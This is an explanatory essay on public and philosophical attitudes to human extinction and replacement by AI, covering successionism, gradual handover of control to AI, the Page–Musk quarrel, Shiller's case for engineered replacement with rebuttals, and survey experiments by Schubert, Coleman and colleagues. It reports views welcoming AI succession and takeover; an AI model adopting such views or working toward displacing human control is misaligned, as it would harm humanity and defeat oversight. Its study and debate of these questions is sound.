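# Public attitudes to human extinction and to replacement by AI, and how survey wording shapes the answers

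## Extinction, succession and why people are asked about them

Research on public attitudes to the end of humanity covers two questions. One is whether it would be bad if humanity ended, and the other is whether it would be bad if humanity ended and AI carried on. Pollsters and psychologists have asked the public the first question fairly often and the second rarely. Answers to the first are not a reliable guide to the second, because the same person can answer them differently. Someone who minds extinction because music and science would vanish from the universe may mind it less if machines continued both. But the machines would be no comfort to someone who minds it because of the people who would be gone, and that person may even find the outcome worse, because something pushed those people aside.

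Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species, whether or not anything succeeds it. Near-extinction is a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves enough survivors for the species to recover. Succession is AI systems replacing humanity as the main bearers of civilisation, with humans gone or no longer in charge. An asteroid strike could cause extinction without succession, and succession could occur without extinction if machines ran everything while billions of people lived on as their dependants. Successionism is the view that succession by suitable AI would be acceptable or good.

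The word "humanity" causes trouble of its own. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* complains that two groups use it for more than our species: transhumanists, who want to remake human beings with technology, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the very long future. Both, on this account, count posthuman descendants as part of "humanity" so long as they have capacities such as consciousness. The last *Homo sapiens* could then die, conscious machines could inherit the planet, and no "human extinction" would have taken place. The essay is a polemic by a self-declared humanist, but the ambiguity is real. A respondent who meets the phrase "the end of humanity" in a questionnaire has no way of telling which sense the pollster had in mind. (Most people, presumably, think of the species.)

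Not everyone who would welcome human extinction is a successionist. Truthdig also describes philosophical pessimists, who think human life holds too much suffering to be worth continuing, and radical environmentalists, who think only our disappearance can save what is left of nature. They hold a pro-extinctionist view, meaning that human extinction would be better than continued existence, at least if it came about acceptably. They want nothing like us to come afterwards, whereas successionists want a successor.

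### Four routes to succession

AI could replace humanity by killing everyone. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, meant something like this when he described the bad case in 2023 as "lights out for all of us" (quoted in Truthdig).

Humanity could also die out through falling births, with people having fewer and fewer children, growing old in comfort and leaving the world to machines. This is one form of painless extinction, which means extinction without violent death or suffering. It is useful to researchers because it lets people judge the end of humanity separately from any killing.

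People could gradually lose control to AI without anyone disappearing. In TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Altman describes people ceding control of the future, on purpose or by accident, to far more capable systems and then being unable to recover it. This became a public quarrel in November 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, a news report had described the view that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems as common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied holding this view and called turning over governance to AI "a bad idea". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also rejected a gradual handover, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, uses "handoverism"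 to mean planning to let AIs take charge, and argues that most AI companies and their leaders know it is unwanted but have no better plan. Amodei also objected that people confuse AI governing the world with AI doing a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. A survey item about "letting AI make decisions" would also fail to distinguish between the two.

Finally, humans might change into something else. Altman wrote in a 2017 blog post, discussed in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, that people could either serve as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge with it. Full merging would mean uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of a person's mind. The Nation's article argues that uploaded people would differ so much from biological ones that they would form a new species. If so, uploading everyone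 would be human extinction by the definition above. Someone who judges survival by descent, or by memory and personality, could just as well think that humanity had survived.

If a survey question describes the scenario only as "AI replaces humanity", respondents have to imagine how it happens. Someone who pictures a massacre will answer differently from someone who pictures great-grandchildren with brain implants, even though the two may not disagree about anything moral.

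### How the question left philosophy

For a long time, only a few roboticists and philosophers discussed succession, and Truthdig quotes two of them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described himself in a 1989 article as someone who "cheerfully concludes" that the human race is in its last century. The philosopher Derek Shiller later argued that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to artificial creatures with better lives.

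The idea reached a wider audience through an anecdote about Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), the two men argued at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015 about whether AI would elevate humanity or destroy it. Page ended by calling Musk a "specieist", a person who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. The word comes from animal ethics, where it describes someone prejudiced in favour of their own species. The charge shifts the burden of proof to those who prefer humans.

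Accounts of the quarrel differ, including on what Page was defending. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at a birthday party in 2013, as Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports. According to Metz and colleagues, Page predicted that humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Musk's own version is the starkest. He testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*). Musk gave that account while suing OpenAI, and it supported his claim about why he had helped to found it. The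 jury rejected the suit in May 2026, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Page may therefore have been defending a merger, a contest or a world with no people in it, so the most famous statement of successionism is unclear on a point that a survey question would need to specify.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) gave the idea a following from 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wants AI developed as fast as possible, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan have publicly supported it. Statements from the movement have varied on whether it is successionist. One issue of its newsletter denies any wish to get rid of humans and lists human flourishing among its core values, while another describes the movement as not "human-centric". When someone on X asked Verdon whether the consciousness he hoped to preserve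 could be non-human, he replied that it could. Truthdig, which collected these statements, suspects that the friendlier ones are marketing. The statements may equally come from different people in a loose movement who never settled the matter.

By 2025 successionists were holding conferences. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised it around what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. The Center for Genetics and Society carries a report of another gathering under the same name, in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, for which Faggella's invitation stressed "posthuman transition" over AI that stays a tool. When Brad Carson,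 a former member of Congress, told the New York audience that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

Samuel found the guests divided. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going. One biologist wanted AI to plan the merger of humans and machines and then direct its own evolution, and accepted that only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because the AIs had been trained on human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Samuel concludes that the view is becoming highly influential, and points to guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Attendance is weak evidence that a guest holds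 the view, though, since Carson attended too.

Faggella's argument centres on consciousness, the capacity for experience, which he compares to a flame, with humanity as the torch that currently carries it. He argues that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences better than any of ours, we should let it. Samuel offers the humanist objection that value is always value to someone, that there is no cosmic standpoint from which to rank species, and that human beings are valuable to human beings. She thinks humanists need to say more than this, because "human" has never been a fixed category and people will go on changing themselves. Truthdig goes further than Samuel and opposes any posthuman replacing or marginalising our species in the coming centuries or millennia. The two camps disagree on two questions of moral theory: whether anyone can impartially weigh human lives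 against better non-human ones, and whether people would be obliged to step aside if the comparison went against them.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a less flattering explanation of the view's appeal. It argues that people who build AI while believing it dangerous are under strain, and that the strain is worse the closer they are to the work. Ideas that relieve the strain spread among them, including successionism, which lets them see themselves as heroes of a story that ends well. This hypothesis is about why the belief spreads, so it could be right even if successionism were true. But it is a reason not to assume that AI developers' attitudes are representative of other people's.

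These writings offer mostly assertions about what everybody else thinks. Samuel writes that the average person would probably find the successionists' answers repugnant. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* claims that nobody voted for machines that replace us, "nor would they if given the chance". Both claims are plausible, but testing them requires asking people.

### Four things a survey can ask

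A pollster can ask how likely an outcome is, how worried the respondent is about it, how good or bad it would be, or what anyone should do about it. Writers often treat these questions as interchangeable. Truthdig, for example, opens by saying that Americans are increasingly worried about human extinction, and cites two polls. In one, from 2017, roughly 40% of the public put the odds that global warming would cause human extinction at 50% or higher, which is an estimate of likelihood. In the other, a later poll, 55% were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The two polls can't show that worry rose, because only the second measured worry and it concerned a different hazard. Neither measured how bad respondents thought extinction would be.

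Ruth, an invented respondent, is a retired bookkeeper of 74 with no children. She puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century at 30% and thinks that would be as bad as anything could be. She isn't very worried, though, because she expects to be dead by then and her hip bothers her more. She also opposes a government ban on the most advanced AI because she thinks some other country would build it anyway. A journalist who saw only her answer on worry might wrongly report that she doesn't care about extinction, and one who saw only her answer on the ban might wrongly report that she is happy for AI to take over. Even together, her four answers don't show what she would think if the AI that replaced us were conscious and kind.

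Worry is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it depends on how likely and how bad people think an outcome is, and on how close it feels. News can raise it without changing anyone's values. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls an online panic, as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. If a poll the following week had found more worry, the most likely reason would be that people had learned of these estimates.

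Questions about what to do are weak in a different way, because whoever writes them chooses the options. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project brought together about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide Claude. *Obsolete* argues that such exercises let people say how they would adjust the AI but not whether it should exist.

### Samples, weights and conditions

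In a random sample, the pollster draws people by chance from the whole population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up for a survey panel, often for small payments. It is cheaper, but it tends to contain too many people who have spare time and like surveys. Pollsters partly correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily than others. If people over 65 make up 25% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each of them counts 2.5 times and everyone else about 0.83 times. This corrects for age but not for traits that nobody measured, such as a taste for science fiction, which could well affect answers about AI successors.

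In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a question, called conditions, and randomly assign each respondent to one. This spreads parents, pessimists and science-fiction readers about evenly across the conditions, so if the average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. This difference is called a framing effect. Random assignment does not require random sampling, so experimenters can detect framing effects in an opt-in sample. For example, they might find that describing extinction as painless makes their respondents judge it less harshly, but still have a poor estimate of how many people in the country would call it bad.

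Random assignment also cannot make respondents accept the scenario. A researcher may stipulate that the successors are conscious, happy and peaceful, but a respondent may think that no machine would ever be like that and give her opinion of the machines she expects instead. Answering a hypothetical question without accepting its terms is called scenario rejection. Questions about succession are prone to it because respondents have to take so much on trust.

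## What moral theories say about painless extinction and replacement

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and near-extinction, but he thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was "very much greater". Psychologists later turned this comparison into an experiment.

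Parfit thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and extinction. That answer makes sense if only deaths count. In a world of 8 billion, the war kills 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone else adds 80 million deaths, so the first step is 99 times as bad as the second.

Parfit was concerned with the future that extinction would prevent. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would fill less than a second. Survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could rebuild and continue that history, but a war that killed everyone would end it.

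He thought two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the loss of future people's happiness. Others, who care little about that sum but a great deal about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would regret the loss of future achievements. Neither reason requires future beings to be human, so on either view, happy or inventive machines could make up for some of the loss.

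A person's answer to Parfit's question is also limited evidence of their moral theory. Suppose a respondent thinks the loss of the future is as bad as a billion deaths, on top of the deaths themselves. She cares about the future, but she'll still say the gap between peace and near-extinction is bigger than the gap between near-extinction and extinction. The first gap is 7.92 billion deaths, and the second is equivalent to 1.08 billion, made up of the last 80 million deaths and a billion for the lost future. She would give the opposite answer only if she thought the loss of the future was worse than 7.84 billion deaths.

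### Dying out and being gone

Billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and too young. Extinction seems to differ in that nobody outlives the dead, and Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, raises the puzzle of why that should matter so much.

Philosophers separate the process of dying out from the state of being gone. They mostly agree about the process. What they call the consensus view is that extinction is bad at least insofar as people suffer or die early against their will, and even most of those who would like humanity to end accept this. They disagree about whether the state of being gone also matters morally.

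On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only insofar as the way it happens is bad. A plague that kills everyone is the worst possible plague because it has the most victims. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because it ends humanity's future, and Parfit thought this loss far worse than all the deaths before it. Pro-extinctionists think the last death makes the outcome less bad, because nobody is left to suffer or do damage.

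Someone who holds the equivalence view may still regard a war that kills 8 billion people as the worst thing that could happen and spend a career trying to prevent it. She can also object to quieter endings, because the view counts any harm they would do to living people. The last generation might grow old alone, with no nurses and nobody to take over whatever they had worked for. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that people who knew humanity was about to end would lose heart in much of what now gives their lives value.

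Equivalence theorists disagree about whether a painless, instant death for everyone would be bad. Followers of Epicurus think death can't harm the person who dies, because she no longer exists to be harmed. Most people think death deprives her of the rest of her life. If so, killing everyone in their sleep would be very bad. A survey question meant to measure only what people think of humanity no longer existing therefore has to rule out early death and a miserable last generation, as well as pain.

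The further-loss view takes several forms, because people disagree about what would be lost. In 2013, Beckstead, Singer and Wage granted that billions of painful deaths would be very bad, but thought the absence of future generations would be by far the worst part, on the grounds that those generations matter as much as ours and could be very numerous. Parfit's other group would miss the achievements. Some people would mind that nobody remembered the dead, or that great projects such as a complete science stayed unfinished. Others care about humanity itself, with its songs, jokes and family dinners, partly because loving something means wanting it to last. All these people reach the same verdict on an extinction that leaves nothing behind, but they disagree when humanity leaves a successor.

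Pro-extinctionists are rare. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, calls their view antinatalism. The best-known defender of such a view, David Benatar, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children, and he rules out killing. Someone who calls an empty world "better" may think it only the least bad option, rather than a good one.

### A world that stops having children

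Magnus Vinding (2022), writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, tries to separate the absence of future people from everything else that might make extinction bad. He imagines a world in which nobody wants children. Its people are no worse off for having none, and machines without feelings care for them in old age. They know their choice will end the species and think this is the best outcome. Humanity therefore dies out without anyone dying violently or having their wishes overridden.

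Vinding finds it hard to say what would be bad about humanity dying out because everyone chose not to have children, and he takes this as evidence against the idea that extinction is bad because it prevents happy lives. He then imagines a button that would force everyone to have children, leading to a vast, happy population. In a harsher version, the button would also make everyone now alive suffer intensely for a large part of their lives. People who place great value on creating happy lives would endorse forcing everyone into parenthood if they pressed the button. If they refused, then countless happy generations apparently can't outweigh the wishes of a single one, and Vinding concludes that creating happy lives can't matter all that much.

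The best reply is that refusing to press doesn't imply anything about how much those lives are worth. A surgeon may refuse to kill one patient to get organs for five others because she thinks some things may never be done to a person, however much good would result. Her refusal doesn't mean she thinks five lives are worth less than one. In the same way, someone can believe that Vinding's people are passing up a magnificent future, that this is a terrible pity, and that no one has the right to force them to have babies.

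Classical utilitarians cannot use this reply. Roberts's account of antinatalism accepts "for the moment" a close connection between which outcome is better and which choice is right, but classical utilitarians always accept it. If pressing is the only way to get the happier future, and that future is happy enough, they have to press. Henry Sidgwick, whom Parfit cites, saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. Vinding's dilemma is therefore a serious problem for classical utilitarians and a much smaller one for people who hold a further-loss view but also believe in rights.

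A button that forces nobody to do anything would better test the value of creating happy lives. Suppose pressing it starts a thriving colony of people in a distant galaxy whom Vinding's people will never meet. Anyone who would gladly press it puts some value on creating happy lives, while anyone who is indifferent agrees with Vinding for better reasons than a horror of forced parenthood.

A survey could get different answers to whether this extinction would be bad, whether the childless people would be doing wrong, and whether anyone should stop them. Scenario rejection is also a risk, because respondents may not believe that eight billion people would all agree. If they imagine a minority longing for children, they will be judging a sadder world than the one Vinding describes.

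### The case for accepting a successor

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives a careful version of the argument that artificial minds should replace humanity. He starts by assuming that we'll be able to build minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we can leave out our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and wanting things we can't have.

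Shiller's moral premise starts from something most people accept, that it's wrong to enrich ourselves a little when future generations would lose far more as a result. Explaining why it's wrong is a well-known problem. Burning more coal today changes who meets whom, and so changes which people exist in 2150. The people who suffer from the heat then can't say that we made them worse off, because without the coal they would never have existed. Shiller reasons that if burning it is still wrong, that must be because it leads to a worse-off population in place of a better-off one, whoever the individuals are. If so, it should also count against us to pass up a much better-off population that we could have brought about with little sacrifice.

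He argues that human lives are far from the best possible, and that artificial lives could come much closer and would probably need less land, food and energy. He therefore calls on us to engineer our own extinction.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from having children. Births would taper off over the generations, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company, so they wouldn't face the loneliness that troubles equivalence theorists. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for the species to do but leaves open whether it is a duty.

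He also answers the objection that struggle and imperfection make life richer, saying we could build the right amount of both into the machines. He thinks curing humans of their defects would be harder than starting afresh, and cured humans would still need food. For people who value variety, he suggests making the machines more varied, and he is willing to keep a token number of humans in small communities. If those humans were kept, his proposal would be for succession without extinction.

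The weakest part of the argument is Shiller's requirement that replacement come at a "comparatively low cost to ourselves". If most people would be heartbroken to learn that there will be no more human beings, the cost is not low. Shiller puts such feelings down to a bias like favouring one's own race or sex, and one could argue that distress rooted in prejudice shouldn't count for much. His case therefore depends on whether loving humanity really is like those biases. Readers may also hesitate at a footnote in which Shiller suggests that eradicating all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial creatures is about as plausible as replacing humans. He accepts that opponents may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

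### The case against

Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, denies that favoring humans is comparable to racism. Like the journalist Sigal Samuel, he appeals to what matters to us rather than to the universe. He argues that racists who had to justify themselves made false claims about intelligence or character, because "he's white" doesn't work as a reason, whereas people who hear that there are human beings in a burning building try to rescue them without asking for any further fact. He adds that anyone who would put rationality or self-awareness in place of humanity must also explain why the universe should care about those qualities.

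Williams tests this with imagined aliens rather than AI. The aliens are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, and they conclude that things in this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who has given up all loyalty to the species may have to agree with them. If she hesitates, she has to ask whether her hesitation is just another prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left at that point.

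That is a good question, but it's different from whether the aliens are right. A person could side with the humans and still admit that the aliens' world would be better. How much loyalty should count isn't fixed either, and Williams concedes that group loyalties often bring lies and violence. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends his conclusions against several complaints from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including that Williams plays down speciesism's similarity to racism, ignores how arbitrary species membership is, and relies on internalism, a disputed theory on which people's reasons depend on what they already care about. If internalism is true, Williams's argument may give no reason to side with humans to the researchers who look forward to a Worthy Successor, because they don't feel the loyalty he describes.

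*Why I am not a successionist* appeals to family attachment. Its author prefers family members to strangers with similar traits, and wouldn't sterilise or kill them to make room for smarter, kinder, happier people. Most readers will agree, but sterilising and killing are wrong regardless of who comes next, so their agreement may not depend on family attachment. The argument is also stronger for people who already exist than for those who don't. A mother wouldn't swap her daughter for a nicer girl, but before conceiving she had no particular daughter to be loyal to, and Shiller is asking about children nobody has conceived yet. An objection to his view based on attachment therefore has to appeal to something that continues across generations, such as a language, a faith or the human family as a whole, and many people do have attachments like that.

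Living people also have a claim to be asked. Everyone in Vinding's world agrees to the ending, but in the real world a few companies could bring about succession without anyone else's consent. People can object to having a successor imposed on them, even a worthy one, just as they can object to a burglar who would spend their money better than they do. This objection doesn't depend on a theory about the value of the species. However, it no longer applies if everyone consents, and it doesn't show that the resulting world would be worse.

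Another doubt is whether machines would have experiences at all. Shiller finds this doubt reasonable, especially the version that says we could never know, but he says it doesn't affect the moral question. It would matter a lot to anyone who had to decide whether to replace humans. Suppose there would be twice as many machines as humans, with lives twice as good. If the machines certainly have experiences, replacement means four times as much happiness. If the chance that they have any is 20%, the expected total is only 0.8 times what humans would have had, so replacement is the worse choice even for someone who cares only about total happiness.

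### Six cases

The table shows what each view implies about six endings, compared with humanity carrying on much as it does now. In the two violent cases, a war kills everyone. In voluntary childlessness, everyone freely decides to have no children. In the other three, a symptomless virus makes everyone infertile, but nobody dies early and the old are well cared for. These three differ only in what happens afterwards. "Flourishing" AI has experiences and leads better lives than ours. The further-loss view has three columns, which differ in what people think disappears.

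| Case | Equivalence view | Further loss: happiness | Further loss: achievements | Further loss: humanity itself | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent extinction, no heir | Terrible, because of the deaths | Terrible, and the lost future makes it far worse | Terrible, and the lost future makes it far worse | Terrible, and the loss of humanity makes it far worse | Terrible to go through, better once over |
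| Painless extinction, no heir | Not bad, unless infertility harms the living | Very bad | Very bad | Very bad | Better outcome, but wrong to impose |
| Voluntary childlessness | Not bad | Very bad, though perhaps nobody does wrong | Very bad, though perhaps nobody does wrong | Very bad, though perhaps nobody does wrong | Better, and the acceptable way to end |
| Violent replacement by flourishing AI | Terrible, because of the deaths | Terrible, but the heirs' happiness could outweigh it | Terrible, but achievement continues | Terrible, and the heir is no comfort | Terrible to go through, and the heirs may suffer too |
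| Painless replacement by flourishing AI | Not bad, unless infertility harms the living | Good | Little lost, perhaps a gain | Very bad | Depends on whether the heirs suffer or do damage |
| Painless replacement by AI without experience | Not bad, unless infertility harms the living | Very bad | Depends on whether achievement needs a conscious achiever | Very bad | As with no heir, unless the machines do damage |

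Asking only about violent extinction barely distinguishes the views, because it is terrible on all of them. It is more useful to compare violent extinction with painless extinction, with no successor in either case. Equivalence theorists have almost no objection if extinction is painless, while further-loss theorists still have most of theirs.

Researchers can find out what people think is lost in extinction by asking about painless extinction with and without a flourishing successor. Someone who cares about happiness would judge it very bad without the successor and good with it. Someone who cares about humanity itself would judge it bad in both cases. An equivalence theorist would also give the same answer in both cases, but her reason is that she sees little wrong with painless extinction. A respondent who says the successor makes no difference could therefore hold either of two nearly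 opposite views, and only her answer about painless extinction with no successor will show which.

If the AI that replaces humanity has no experiences, people who care about happiness would value the universe no more than an empty one. At least some people who care about achievement would disagree, because they think a theorem is worth having even if nobody enjoys proving it. The lack of experience also reverses the positions of pessimists and successionists on replacement, since a pessimist who wants suffering to end has less to fear from machines that feel nothing.

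Extinction caused by a virus that makes people infertile differs from extinction caused by voluntary childlessness only in whether people chose it. A respondent who condemns the first but accepts the second is objecting to extinction being forced on people, and may have no view about the value of future people.

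## Experiments on how bad people find human extinction

Most people say that human extinction would be bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans picked "bad" when given a choice between "bad" and "not bad". Their average rating was 5.61 on a scale from 1 (definitely not bad) to 7 (definitely bad). They also felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction (6.01 out of 7), and thought that preventing it deserved funding ahead of areas such as education and health care (5.43, where 4 means equally important).

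The majority who call extinction bad shrinks a little when people can also answer "neither". In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% said bad, 21% to 27% said neither, and 7% to 9% said good. Some of the "good" answers may be jokes or slips, and all three samples were opt-in, so the share of people who think extinction would be good is uncertain. The proposal for *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute project on public views of extinction, also raises the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even welcome it.

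In one of the American samples, 66% called extinction bad, but 74% then answered above the midpoint of a scale from "not bad at all" to "extremely bad". So some people who had declined to call extinction bad then rated it as fairly bad. The scale, which had no option for "good", and the question, "How bad would it be", may have influenced their answers.

Coleman and colleagues also gave respondents a list of possible reasons. The ones they endorsed most strongly were that extinction would destroy all human progress, that it would break our duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer. The equivalence view accounts for only the last of these. Most respondents had pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved a lot of suffering. When the researchers asked about pain separately, respondents judged painful extinction worse than painless extinction, but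 on average still judged the painless kind bad. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the public objects to painless extinction, although the average is compatible with a sizeable minority seeing nothing wrong with it.

How bad people find extinction depends partly on how good they expect the future to be. Schubert and colleagues asked their 183 American participants how good the future would be if humanity survived, and the average answer was close to "about as good as the present". Those who expected a better future judged extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The researchers also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Answers averaged just above the midpoint and correlated more weakly with the badness of extinction, at 0.22. Someone who calls extinction "not so bad" may therefore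 value future people as much as anyone else does, but expect their lives to go badly.

A preference for humanity lasting a long time could also play a part. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, described two worlds, one with 1 million people at a time for 300,000 years and another with 1 billion at a time for 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness were the same in both, so a classical utilitarian should be indifferent. People preferred the longer history. They may want humanity to continue for its own sake, or want things that take time, such as science. But their preference could also reflect scenario rejection, if they doubted that people living under a 300-year deadline would be just as happy.

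### Parfit's comparison as an experiment

Schubert and colleagues turned Parfit's comparison of peace, near-extinction and extinction into a survey question to find out whether people think extinction is uniquely bad. Respondents in the control condition read about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. The researchers replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations. They did not specify the type of catastrophe, and they lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable.

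Using 80% instead of Parfit's 99% also makes it easier to judge extinction uniquely bad. In a world of 8 billion, an 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and extinction kills the remaining 1.6 billion as well, so a respondent only has to think the lost future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. With 99%, the threshold is 7.84 billion deaths.

Respondents first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Only those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% killed worst saw a second page, which asked whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% killed or between 80% and 100% killed.

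In the British control condition, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking. Of those 213, 50 (23%) found extinction uniquely bad, so Parfit had guessed correctly that most people would not.

The ranking step removed 44 people from that condition, and some of them may not have been careless. Someone might think it better for everyone to die at once than for 1.6 billion people to survive in a ruined world. That person would rank extinction as better than near-extinction and never reach the second page. A pro-extinctionist who ranked extinction best would also be removed. When asked about the unexpected rankings after a 2018 talk, Schubert said that online surveys always produce some answers that are hard to understand and that he wouldn't read much into them. He may be right about many of these people, but the procedure can't distinguish careless respondents from those with unusual moral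 views.

The four other conditions changed the scenario or the text around it. The animals condition replaced people with zebras. In the sterilisation condition, the catastrophe made 80% or 100% of people infertile but killed nobody. The salience condition kept the deaths and added a reminder to think about long-term consequences. In the utopia condition, respondents were told that the future would be wonderful if humanity survived. The main study had 1,251 British respondents, and the researchers repeated it with 855 Americans. They also ran the control and utopia conditions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk (here, the risk of human extinction) as their most important cause.

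The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Condition | British public | American public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Animals | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | not tested | not tested |
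| Salience | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

Three of the chi-squared values that Schubert and colleagues printed for the British study don't match these counts. The chi-squared test measures how far apart two shares are compared with what chance would produce, and here a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Recalculating from the printed counts gives 20.10 for animals against control (printed as 8.82), 30.30 for salience against control (printed as 29.90) and 119.33 for utopia against control (printed as 30.30). These look like copying slips, because each printed value is correct for another comparison (8.82 for the American animals condition, 29.90 for utopia against salience, and 30.30 for British salience against control). The recalculated values are all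 higher than the printed ones, so the conclusions stand. The values for the British sterilisation condition and the American study do match the counts.

### Attention to the deaths

Schubert and colleagues explain the control result by saying that people focus on the immediate deaths, and near-extinction already involves most of those. If so, more people should find extinction uniquely bad when they focus less on the victims. Among British participants, the share rose from 23% to 44% when the question was about zebras instead of people, and to 47% when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them.

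Conservation campaigns may also explain the zebra result. They have taught people to think of animals in terms of species, and they warn about losses like that of the last zebra. If respondents applied that habit to the question, the result is weaker evidence of how they think about human victims.

The sterilisation condition matters more here because it is the closest of the five to painless extinction. Its result does not show that people changed their minds about the future, though it is easy to misread that way.

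Suppose a respondent thinks losing humanity's future is as bad as a billion deaths, and being unable to have children is a tenth as bad as dying. In the control condition, near-extinction involves 6.4 billion deaths. Going from there to extinction adds the equivalent of 2.6 billion, with 1.6 billion for the further deaths and a billion for the lost future. The first step is worse, so she says extinction is not uniquely bad. In the sterilisation condition, near-extinction is as bad as 0.64 billion deaths. Going from there to extinction adds the equivalent of 1.16 billion, with 0.16 billion for the extra infertility and a billion for the lost future. The second step is now worse, so she says extinction is uniquely bad. She values the future the same in both conditions, but her answer changes because its loss stands out more without the deaths.

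For the same reason, the condition doesn't show whether people accept a painless end. Schubert and colleagues' question measures which loss people think is greater, but not how bad they think it is. Someone who thinks universal infertility would be a horror and someone who thinks it would be a mild pity can both say that the step from 80% to 100% is the greater loss. Coleman and colleagues provide better evidence of how bad people think a painless end would be, since they found that people on average judged painless extinction bad.

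The sterilisation text is also not a pure test of what people think of humanity no longer existing. It imposes infertility on people who wanted children. If everyone is infertile, the last generation also grows old with no younger people around, so a respondent who holds the equivalence view could find extinction uniquely bad in this condition without caring about the lost future. The text never mentions extinction, so respondents had to work out that humanity would eventually die out, and some may have assumed that medicine would find a cure.

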